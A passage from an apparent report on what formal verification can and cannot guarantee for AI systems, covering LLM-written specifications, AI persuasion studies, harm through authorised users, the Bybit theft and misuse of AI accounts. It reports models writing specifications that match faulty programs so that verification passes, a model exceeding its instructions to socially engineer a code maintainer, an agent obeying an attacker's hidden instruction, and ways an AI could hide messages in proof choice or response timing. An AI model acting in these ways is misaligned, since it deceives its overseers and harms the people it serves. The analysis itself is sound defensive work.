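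Measured error rates vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which an AI writes a program in Dafny and the verifier checks it. The verifier accepted 99.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers on a standard set of short programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted answers placed no requirement on the program's output. The prompt had not asked for one, so the result shows that a high pass rate alone is little evidence that a program is correct, but it doesn't measure whether the model can write good specifications.

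Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which does require a specification for each component. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The specifications most likely missed part of the task, though faulty tests or tools could also have caused failures.

*Spec-Harness* covers almost 15,000 verified specifications for Java programs, most of them written by models that are now old. Of these, 22.7% placed no requirement on the output, and in 5.6% the model had altered the program it was supposed to describe. Only 35.6% both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs.

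#### When the program is already wrong

A specification matters most when the program has a mistake. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 incorrect C programs from programming contests, together with the written requirements, without telling the models that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't meet its requirement.

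Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs, including GPT-5.5, the strongest, at 26%. That figure may understate GPT-5.5's ability, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify many of its more complicated specifications.

Most of the bad specifications caused no harm because verification failed anyway. In 33 of the 903 cases (3.7%), GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that the incorrect program satisfied. In 27 of these, the specification appeared to follow the program's mistaken behaviour, and in the other six it was too weak to expose the mistake.

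To see what this means for someone who trusts verified programs, compare it with the results for correct ones. Under the same conditions, GPT-5.5's specifications led to successful verification for 25.2% of 500 correct programs. If half of all submitted programs were wrong, the share of verified programs that were wrong would be:

3.7 / (3.7 + 25.2) ≈ 13%

So verification would cut the chance that a program is wrong from one in two to about one in eight. That is a real improvement, but much less than people usually expect from a proof.

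Letting the models revise their specifications in response to feedback from the verifier did not reliably help. With feedback, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 166 of the correct programs instead of 110, but on the incorrect programs its faithful specifications fell from 256 to 251. A model that tries to make verification succeed can write a specification that describes what the faulty program does.

#### Better results and better checks

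The most favourable figure comes from *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026). Its system, LeetProof, wrote specifications for 188 programming problems, and five (2.6%) misrepresented the problem. The human-written reference specifications had 16 inconsistencies. An AI judge missed seven errors in LeetProof's first attempts, and tests on random inputs then caught two of them.

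AI can therefore write specifications at least as well as people when the problem is short and clearly stated and the system checks its work. But programming exercises are close to the best case, because their descriptions are meant to be complete and testers can run the program on examples. The company has no list of correct outputs for "the agent causes no catastrophe".

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tries to find errors after the specification is written. One model translates the formal specification into plain English, and a second compares the translation with the original request. The first model doesn't see the request because a model that sees both texts at once is more likely to read the request into the specification. In one example, the request was to remove the first item of a list, but the translation showed that the specification described removing the last.

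Amster and colleagues tested this on 182 faulty Dafny specifications, all of which pass verification, and 180 sound ones. The two-step method caught 94.5% of the faulty ones. On theorems written in Lean, it caught 88.4% of the faulty ones, while a single model given a list of common errors caught 95.9%, but the two-step method raised fewer false alarms. These are useful rates for a first check. A safety case that relied on the method alone would still have to allow for it missing roughly one in 18 faulty Dafny specifications and one in nine faulty Lean theorems.

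Asking the user directly also works. The tool TiCoder shows the user inputs and outputs on which possible programs differ, and asks whether each is right. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri describes, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84%. The method suits questions a person can settle from an example, such as what should happen to repeated items in a list.

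### Cheap proofs make the statement the bottleneck

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude agents worked largely on their own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a multi-year effort to produce such a proof, congratulated Anthropic in Xena's *FLT* (2026). According to a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), people no longer need to write Lean themselves, just as they no longer need to write Python.

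Anthropic reports that the only Lean people wrote for the project was the one-line statement that if a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust the result, because if an agent had misstated an intermediate theorem, the later steps would either have failed or still have followed from the misstated version. The remaining risk is a bug in the checker, such as the one that Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

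Readers have to check the final statement and every definition it relies on. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, but many other theorems need far more definitions. In a discussion of another AI-assisted project in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a reader asked how the team knew that its formal definitions and statements matched the intended mathematics. Auguste Poiroux, a project member, replied that people had checked the critical ones by hand.

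Safety specifications are harder to check than either. For example, "The agent never sends the model's weights outside the company" needs definitions of sending, of the weights and of the company's boundary. A reader has to check whether these definitions cover a compressed copy, a copy sent in small pieces, or a contractor's laptop. The answer depends on what the company's network and staff actually do, whereas a mathematician can settle a disputed definition by checking what other mathematicians mean by it.

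Suppose that verifying a component takes 100 working days, 80 for the proof and 20 for agreeing on the specification and the world model. Even if AI eliminates the labour of the proof, the total falls only to 20 days, a factor of five. This is the limit 1/(1 − f) again, applied to labour. The company's staff can then verify five times as many components while still spending 20 days on each specification and world model. If they verify 50 times as many, they have two days for each.

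A person who spends months on a proof has to understand its specification closely and may notice that something is missing. An agent that finishes overnight may not report the problem, as happened with the document-retrieving agent whose specification required nothing. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro described writing the program and proving it correct as the hard steps. AI has since made both much easier, leaving people with the specification, which no verifier can check.

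## Harm through persuasive outputs

Suppose the company's maintenance agent sends an engineer this message: "The alarm on server 4 is faulty. Please switch it off until Monday." A verified guard confirms that the engineer is on the list of recipients and that the agent is within its daily message quota, then lets the message through. The message is useful if the alarm is faulty, but if the alarm works, it could keep the company from noticing an attack. The event is identical in both cases, so a policy that checks only events has to allow both messages or block both.

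The guard judges the action "send message", but the harm happens later, when a person believes the message and acts on it. Moon and Varshney left manipulation out of their theorem for a similar reason. A proof can still guarantee limits on who receives the agent's messages, how many it sends and how long they are. How much those limits reduce the risk depends on how much harm the permitted messages can do.

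### What a specification against manipulation would have to say

A direct attempt might be:

for every message m and every reader r: reading m does not lead r to do serious harm that r would not otherwise have done

To prove that its AI's messages won't lead to serious harm, the company would need a definition of serious harm and a model of how each reader reacts to each message, including what the reader would have done without it. A rule against messages that lead to harm might block honest advice too, because an engineer who follows good advice can still cause an accident. The specification would also have to distinguish persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them, as Simon (2026) does in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*.

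Developers could instead use a simpler rule, such as forbidding the AI from trying to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs. When the researchers removed the AI's instruction to persuade but still let it supply facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as before. When they stopped it from using facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A rule against persuasive intent would therefore still allow most of the persuasion.

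A rule that allows only true statements looks more promising. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, but telling it to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. To turn that instruction into a guarantee, the company would need a program that recognises every false statement, and the claim that the program does so would be residual. The agent could also mislead with true statements, for example by reporting that server 4 raised three false alarms last month and leaving out the real one.

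Disclosure is the easiest rule to enforce at the boundary, since the guard can add a fixed notice to a conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested such notices on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had proved persuasive on them. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasive effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a plain label did little. But the guard cannot tell which conversations need a notice, and an operator who wants to persuade people covertly will not request one.

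### The problem of modelling the reader

A cautious model of a reader would rule out almost every message, and Ammann concedes that Guaranteed Safe AI does not suit chatbots. But Ammann also wants Guaranteed Safe AI to contain systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can model and exploit human psychology.

A critic with a background in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, asked Ammann to sketch a cautious model of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it. The critic expected that the approach could supply neither. The critic thought developers could then either decide not to build such AI, in which case supporters should say so plainly, or restrict it to tasks where a proof can show that an answer is the only correct one. The critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain under that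 restriction.

Ammann allows for models of large numbers of people, whose behaviour averages out. A cautious model might assume that at most one reader in 10,000 would act on a harmful request. But that limit has to hold for the most persuasive message the AI could write, and experiments test only messages that existing AIs have written. Moon and Varshney's proof still holds for a more capable AI, but the limit on readers might not.

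### Answers that leave the AI no choice

Ammann's most rigorous proposal limits what the AI can choose to say, so it doesn't require a model of the reader. Ammann offered it as a defence against messages that an AI could hide in innocent-looking answers, but it applies equally to persuasion.

Suppose a person asks the AI for the prime factors of 91 in ascending order. The AI has to supply the answer with a proof that it is the only correct one. A verified gate checks the proof and passes on either the answer, "7, 13", or a notice that the AI declined. However well the AI understands human psychology, it can only choose between these two messages, and cannot choose its wording, its tone or which facts to emphasise.

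A choice between two options conveys at most one bit of information, and a choice among N options conveys at most log₂ N bits. If the specification accepts k different answers, the AI can give any of them or decline, so:

information per question ≤ log₂(k + 1) bits

With one acceptable answer, this is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With 1,024 acceptable answers, it is log₂ 1,025, or about 10 bits. Ammann suggests this looser version for tasks where proving that the answer is unique is too hard.

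| Task | Acceptable answers | Information the AI's choice can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise a number, smallest prime first | 1 | At most 1 bit |
| Pick one of 15 free meeting times | 15 | At most 4 bits |
| Pick one of 1,024 approved settings for a machine | 1,024 | At most about 10 bits |
| Write a 300-word reply | No practical limit | 300 bits if each word were a choice of only two, and far more in practice |

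The same result usually has many valid proofs, so an AI could hide a message in its choice of proof. To prevent this, the gate should check the proof and then discard it. The AI could also send information through the timing of its response. If it could answer in any of 60 distinguishable seconds or decline, its response could convey up to log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, even if the question had only one correct answer. The gate can remove the timing information by releasing every response at a fixed time.

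Over n questions with k acceptable answers each, the AI can convey at most n × log₂(k + 1) bits. The message about server 4 has 67 characters, which take 536 bits in standard encoding. An AI could in principle spell it out over 536 questions with unique answers, or over 54 questions with 1,024 acceptable answers each, but only someone who knew the code could read it. A list of prime factors would not persuade an engineer to switch off an alarm, so the AI's ability to persuade ordinary readers is more limited than the number of bits suggests. The bit limit matters more if another AI, or a human accomplice, is reading the answers.

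The AI can also do harm by choosing when to decline. If a company submits 20 designs and builds only those that the AI proves sound, the AI can stall any subset of the sound ones by declining to prove them. Even under the limit, a correct and unique answer to a dangerous question is still dangerous, but the limit ensures that the danger comes from the question and the specification, which people wrote, and not from anything the AI chose to add.

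This method suits tasks that pose a precise question with one answer or a short list of answers, such as calculations, yes-or-no questions about theorems, and scheduling with fixed rules for breaking ties. It mostly doesn't suit programming, since a bug usually has many correct fixes. A rule such as "give the shortest correct fix" would single out one fix if there were no ties, but proving that no shorter fix exists is usually impractical. Summaries, advice and open conversation fit even less well, because nobody can list the acceptable answers. The method would cover little of the maintenance agent's work, because the agent has to explain its changes to the people who approve them.

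### How far AI moves opinions

Experiments have measured how much conversations with AI can shift political opinions. In a 2025 study that Simon describes, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 models. The conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in an American study from the same year, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that chatbots shifted opposition voters by 10 points or more in other tests.

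These studies did not show whether AI could beat professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts, and the debaters chose the issues.

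| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Across these experiments, the AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

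The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Debaters took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A guard can enforce such limits, so a proof could cover them. In this experiment, the limits cut the AI's effect from about 14 points to about 10. If harm rose in proportion to the change in opinion, a proof that the limits always hold would give a risk reduction factor of only about 1.4. An AI held to human speed is still as persuasive as a coached champion, and it can hold many conversations at once unless the guard limits those too.

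Readers would be less help than hoped in enforcing a rule against false claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

Opinions are easier to change than behaviour, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

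Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

People in these experiments had also agreed, for pay, to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they have not. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

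- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument had an effect equivalent to a shift of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. The result doesn't show that covert persuasion is inherently weak, because a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to persuade. One that raises the subject itself would get more, although users might then notice.

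### What separates a changed opinion from a catastrophe

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: people have to receive a message and then accept it. A catastrophe needs at least two more, because someone has to act on the message and the act has to do serious harm before anyone stops it. For a single reader, the probabilities multiply:

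P(harm) = P(reads) × P(accepts, given reads) × P(acts, given accepts) × P(the act succeeds, given acts)

The experiments mostly measure the second factor, but the first also limits persuasion on a mass scale. Simon argues that it is hard to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. Simon also cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, which is not a transformative saving. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuades people as strongly in the real world as it does in studies, although campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to the same models.

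However, many catastrophes would require persuading only one person with the right access to do one harmful thing. The evidence from surveys is much less reassuring here, because an average shift of 13 points on a policy question gives almost no information about the chance that one particular engineer will switch off an alarm. Researchers could not ethically test whether an AI can talk people into serious harm, but AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a security test in which a model went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

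Limiting the number of people an agent can write to helps more when each person is less likely to comply with a harmful request. Suppose, hypothetically, that one stranger in 10,000 would comply. An agent that can write to 10,000 strangers has a 63% chance of finding at least one who does. If the agent were proven able to write only to 20 listed people, the chance would fall to about 0.2%, assuming those people were as cautious as strangers. But the listed people are the company's own staff, who expect sensible requests from the agent. If each had a one-in-100 chance of complying, the chance of at least one doing so would be 18%. Staff could also do the most damage because they have access to the company's systems, whereas most of the strangers excluded by the list could do little.

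Proofs can help more at the last step of the chain. If a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences that a biosafety board has signed, an AI that persuades a technician to order a dangerous, unsigned sequence still cannot get it made. Similarly, if switching off the alarm on server 4 requires a second person's key, the AI fails unless it can persuade both people. In cut-set terms, a proof about the machine rules out one event in every path that needs the machine, however persuasive the AI is. It does not rule out paths that need only ordinary freedoms, such as a person's freedom to hand over a password, move their own money or attack someone.

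The persuasion branch of a safety case would rest on proofs about what people can do with the systems around them and on tests of how well a model persuades. The tests mostly measure changes in opinion, which makes it hard for a developer to say what score would be too dangerous.

### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* listed persuasion as one of the main dangers to track, beside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The three remaining categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means, including its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products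 for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer on the list of risks for further research. Thezvi had considered its inclusion one of the best features of the original framework. Persuading one person to do something irreversible fits the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion well, but shifts in mass opinion fit it poorly because they are slow and mostly fade. Costello and colleagues also found that later corrections could reverse belief in a conspiracy.

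OpenAI has since brought the subject back in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its regulatory obligations. It lists harmful manipulation among the key risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

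Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework as a "critical capability level", a level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that level but calls it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2026) measures this with randomised studies of how well a model's manipulation works and how readily the model resorts to it.

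Google recommends moderate security for the weights of such a model because it reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself. Before releasing a model that has reached the capability level, Google must add a safety case to its assessment of the remaining risk.

This requirement does not cover the company's example. Google classes manipulation as misuse, meaning people using a model to manipulate others, and requires the safety case only for external deployment. A model that manipulated its own developers would instead fall under Google's misalignment rules, which do cover high-risk internal use. Those rules set a lower threshold for models that might get around oversight and undermine human control. At that threshold, Google periodically reassesses the risk, but the framework does not require a safety case.

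## Harm by and through authorised users

If the maintenance agent persuades an engineer to switch off the alarm on server 4, the engineer breaks no access rule, because switching off alarms is part of the job. An authorised user is a person or account entitled to give the system instructions or approve its actions. Harm can come through authorised users in four ways:

1. Deliberate misuse: an entitled user knowingly does harm with the system.
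2. Honest mistake: an entitled user gives a harmful instruction or approval by misjudgement.
3. Deception: someone tricks an entitled user into an instruction or approval that the user would otherwise refuse.
4. Stolen credentials: someone else acts with an entitled user's password or key.

An AI agent with its own account can also be an authorised user. The customer-service agent that obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction and billed the attacker's gift card was deceived in this sense.

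### One access rule in four cases

Suppose the company has proved a rule about the program that releases the agent's changes to customers:

for every change c: c goes live ⟹ an account on the approvers' list has signed c

Maya, an engineer, has an account on the list. The rule stays true in all four cases.

| Case | What happens | The unproved claim that turns out false |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Maya signs a change that she knows will leak customer records | Maya acts in good faith |
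| Honest mistake | Maya signs a change without noticing that it deletes the backups | Maya understands what she signs |
| Deception | Maya signs a change that her screen describes wrongly | Maya has accurate information |
| Stolen credentials | An intruder signs a change with Maya's key | Only Maya uses Maya's key |

The log shows the same entry each time, a valid signature from Maya's account. The company wanted a stronger guarantee, that no change goes live unless an honest and well-informed person has checked it. The proved rule implies this only if all four claims in the last column are true.

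The proof does rule out a fifth case, in which a bug in the program lets someone without any key get a change released. The proof's value depends on how much harm such bugs would otherwise cause.

### Cash machines

In the early 1990s, banks were the largest users of cryptography after governments. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the computer scientist Ross Anderson investigated how people had stolen money through cash machines. The research supported a lawsuit by hundreds of customers against British banks and building societies, and included interviews with former bank employees and criminals.

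In the usual design, the bank encrypted each account number with a secret key and derived the customer's PIN from the result, so nobody without the key could work out a PIN. Equipment makers worried most about sophisticated technical attacks, such as code-breaking. Anderson found that most fraud came from implementation errors and management failures. Only two of the technical attacks in his survey had caused losses, and both could just as easily count as implementation failures.

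Much of the fraud needed inside access. Banks in English-speaking countries dismissed about 1% of their staff each year for disciplinary reasons, often for petty theft. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that issued cards and PINs through its branches might expect staff to steal cards and PINs about twice every business day. Most banks seemed to have missed the original goal, which was to prevent systematic fraud unless at least two employees colluded.

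As the procedure required, senior managers and auditors at one bank met to create a secret key that the bank would share with VISA. They typed it on a laptop lent by a contractor, which none of them had reason to trust. The contractor had set the laptop to record everything, and later used the recording to recover the key behind the bank's PINs, reportedly just for fun.

Banks also misread their records. When employees stole cards, the withdrawals were usually made near the victim's home, and English banks took this as a sign that the customer had been careless. A company with a proved access rule could make the same mistake by treating a valid signature as proof that Maya approved a change.

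Anderson's survey describes the fraud that remained after banks adopted encryption. It doesn't measure how much fraud the encryption prevented, so it is evidence about the residual share and not about f. Anderson also warned that the pattern could change. In many countries, organised crime ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically once it began targeting them.

### What breach records count

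Security companies now have much larger samples. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 breaches, almost all from November 2024 to October 2025. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of them, up from 60% a year earlier.

That figure counts only unintentional involvement, such as falling for a trick or sending data to the wrong person. Verizon has left malicious insiders out of it since 2024, according to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024). The security company DomainTools reproduces the components from the 2025 edition: credential abuse in 32% of breaches, social actions such as phishing in 23%, errors in 14%, and interaction with malware in 7%. These add up to more than 60% because one breach can involve several of them.

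Verizon's 2026 categories match the four cases roughly:

| Case | Closest category in Verizon's data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Privilege misuse | Just under 4% of breaches |
| Honest mistake | Miscellaneous errors | 8–9% of breaches |
| Deception | Social engineering | 16% of breaches |
| Stolen credentials | Credential abuse at any stage | 39% of breaches other than errors and misuse |

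Even the figure for misuse includes many people who meant no harm. Convenience was a motive in 60% of those breaches, as when employees email company data to a personal account so they can work from home. But Verizon notes that insider breaches are hard to detect, because insiders use access their employer gave them, so the true share may be higher.

Proofs could help prevent some of the 62% as well as the other 38%, because some breaches need both a software flaw and a human slip. Exploited software flaws are now the most common way for attackers to get in. They began 31% of breaches other than errors and misuse, up from 20% a year earlier. That 31% is about 28% of all breaches. If flawless software had prevented all the breaches that began this way, and the attackers had not tried another route, the number of breaches would have fallen by a factor of about 1.4.

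Proofs that limit what an intruder can do after getting in could raise this factor. The jump from 20% to 31% in a year also shows how quickly such shares can change, though part of it may reflect changes in who supplies Verizon's data. A breach is usually far from a catastrophe. These records also leave out mistakes that cause damage without disclosing data, such as the faulty software releases at Knight Capital in 2012 and CrowdStrike in 2024.

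### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, a smart contract that acts only when enough listed people have signed. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, this one needed at least three signers. The rule was of the same type as the company's:

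for every transaction t: the wallet carries out t ⟹ at least three listed signers have signed t

The rule held during the theft. The signers thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

Bybit used wallet software called Safe. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that attackers had compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to propose a disguised transaction, and that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts. Bybit said its own forensic experts had found no sign of an intrusion into its infrastructure. According to *Safe v1.5.0* (2025), the auditing firm Certora had finished formally verifying and manually auditing one version of the contracts five weeks before the theft, although Bybit may have used a different version.

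Two weeks before the Bybit hack, security researcher Josselin Feist said that if 2025 brought a billion-dollar exploit, the cause would be operational security and not a smart contract, according to Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025).

Requiring three signatures protects against one corrupt or careless signer, but gives little protection when all the signers rely on the same false display. Littlewood and Rushby's term C represents this type of common fault. Ten signatures would not have helped much either if all ten signers had trusted the same web page.

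The signers could have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved it without verifying its full details there. Security Alliance's *Secure Multisig Signing Process* recommends that signers compute the transaction's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with a separate tool and compare it with the hash shown on the device. A signer who does this can detect a substituted transaction even if the web page is compromised, but no proof about the wallet can establish that signers will do it.

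### Misuse of AI through ordinary accounts

AI developers face deliberate misuse on a large scale, because nearly anyone can open an account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases and stole private data. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims.

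Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports misuse in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. In one of the most serious cases, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another, an intruder used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The traffic would have appeared to the AI service's provider to come from a paying customer.

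These are the cases Anthropic found most notable. Its data on 793 banned account holders, which Verizon analysed, give a better idea of the typical case. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these account holders as high or critical risk, and dozens of hacking tools already existed for most of the AI-assisted techniques. The AI therefore mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. Neither set of figures includes misuse that Anthropic failed to detect.

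In October 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one Russian and one Iranian, that it said were used for propaganda. The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian one ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local researchers apparently worked in good faith without knowing who employed them, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), so the operation combined deliberate misuse with deception.

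OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so these people should not have had working accounts. A program can check that an account is valid, but not who is using it.

Closing the operators' ChatGPT accounts removed only one of their tools. Huo reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that they used ChatGPT largely to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI had already observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and may involve several AI models, so a proof about one developer's model would not cover the others.

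Developers can't remove the abilities that make misuse possible without also taking them from honest customers who need them. Anthropic argues that the skills behind the 2025 espionage campaign are also crucial for cyber defence. A request to look for weaknesses in a network may come from its owner or from an attacker, and a safeguard at the system's boundary cannot observe the user's purpose.

### Limits on authority that proofs can guarantee

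If a proof can't establish that users will act well, it can still limit what they are able to do. The company could specify and prove all of the following:

- Two approvals: a change goes live only if two different accounts on the list have signed it.
- Spending limits: an account's payments never exceed a fixed total per day.
- Narrow permissions: an account can act only on the systems its role requires.
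- Faithful display: a signing device signs a transaction only after its screen has shown an accurate description of that transaction.

Each limit helps with some of the four cases more than others.

| Limit | Deliberate misuse | Honest mistake | Deception | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | Stops a lone insider | Helps if the second person really checks | Helps unless both people believe the same falsehood | Stops a thief with one key |
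| Spending limit | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss |
| Narrow permissions | Confine the harm to the user's role | Confine the harm | Confine the harm | Confine the harm |
| Faithful display | No help | Some help | Stops a false screen but not a false reason | No help |

#### Two approvals

Suppose each approver has a 2% chance of missing a harmful change. If two approvers check independently, both miss it 0.04% of the time. But if the second approver trusts the first one's signature half the time, both miss it with probability 0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 1%. The second approver then reduces misses by a factor of about 2 instead of 50, though the proof is the same in both cases. Approvers who seldom find anything wrong may well stop looking closely, as pilots and drivers do when they supervise reliable automation.

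The rule also compares accounts, not people. An employee who holds a colleague's key as well as their own can satisfy it alone.

#### Spending limits

A spending limit guarantees a maximum loss only in combination with two other quantities:

total loss ≤ daily limit per account × number of accounts × days until someone intervenes

With a limit of $1,000 a day per account, a thief who uses one stolen key for three weeks can take at most $21,000. A thief who controls 100 accounts can take $2.1 million in the same time. The company can prove that the daily limit holds, but the time to detection depends on people and monitors, and the number of accounts a thief can control depends on how well the company checks identities.

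A similar cap on how much an account can use an AI model would limit harms that require heavy use, such as fraud against thousands of people. It would do little if a single answer gave a user the missing step in making a weapon.

#### Narrow permissions

Some rules about permissions are easy to state, such as "every administrator account requires a second login factor", which a program can check. Yet Verizon reports that 37% of organisations in one dataset had an administrator account on a cloud service without that protection, so enforcing even this simple rule in software would have value.

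The claim that no account has excessive permissions is much harder, because someone has to decide what counts as excessive. Verizon thinks this is nearly impossible to judge well under normal time pressure because cloud settings are so detailed. Half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions in outside suppliers' cloud systems were still open after almost eight months.

#### Faithful display

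A proof about the display would have addressed the Bybit theft directly, provided the description was clear. The line "this gives control of the wallet to an unknown address" would probably have stopped the signers, but a long string of code might not have.

Such a display suits payments better than the maintenance agent's work. A payment fits on one line, but a change to a program may run to thousands, and Maya can look at an exact copy without understanding what it does. The display also wouldn't help with the alarm on server 4. It would correctly show that the engineer was switching off the alarm, but the agent's reason for asking would be false.

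#### Flaws in the limits and changes to them

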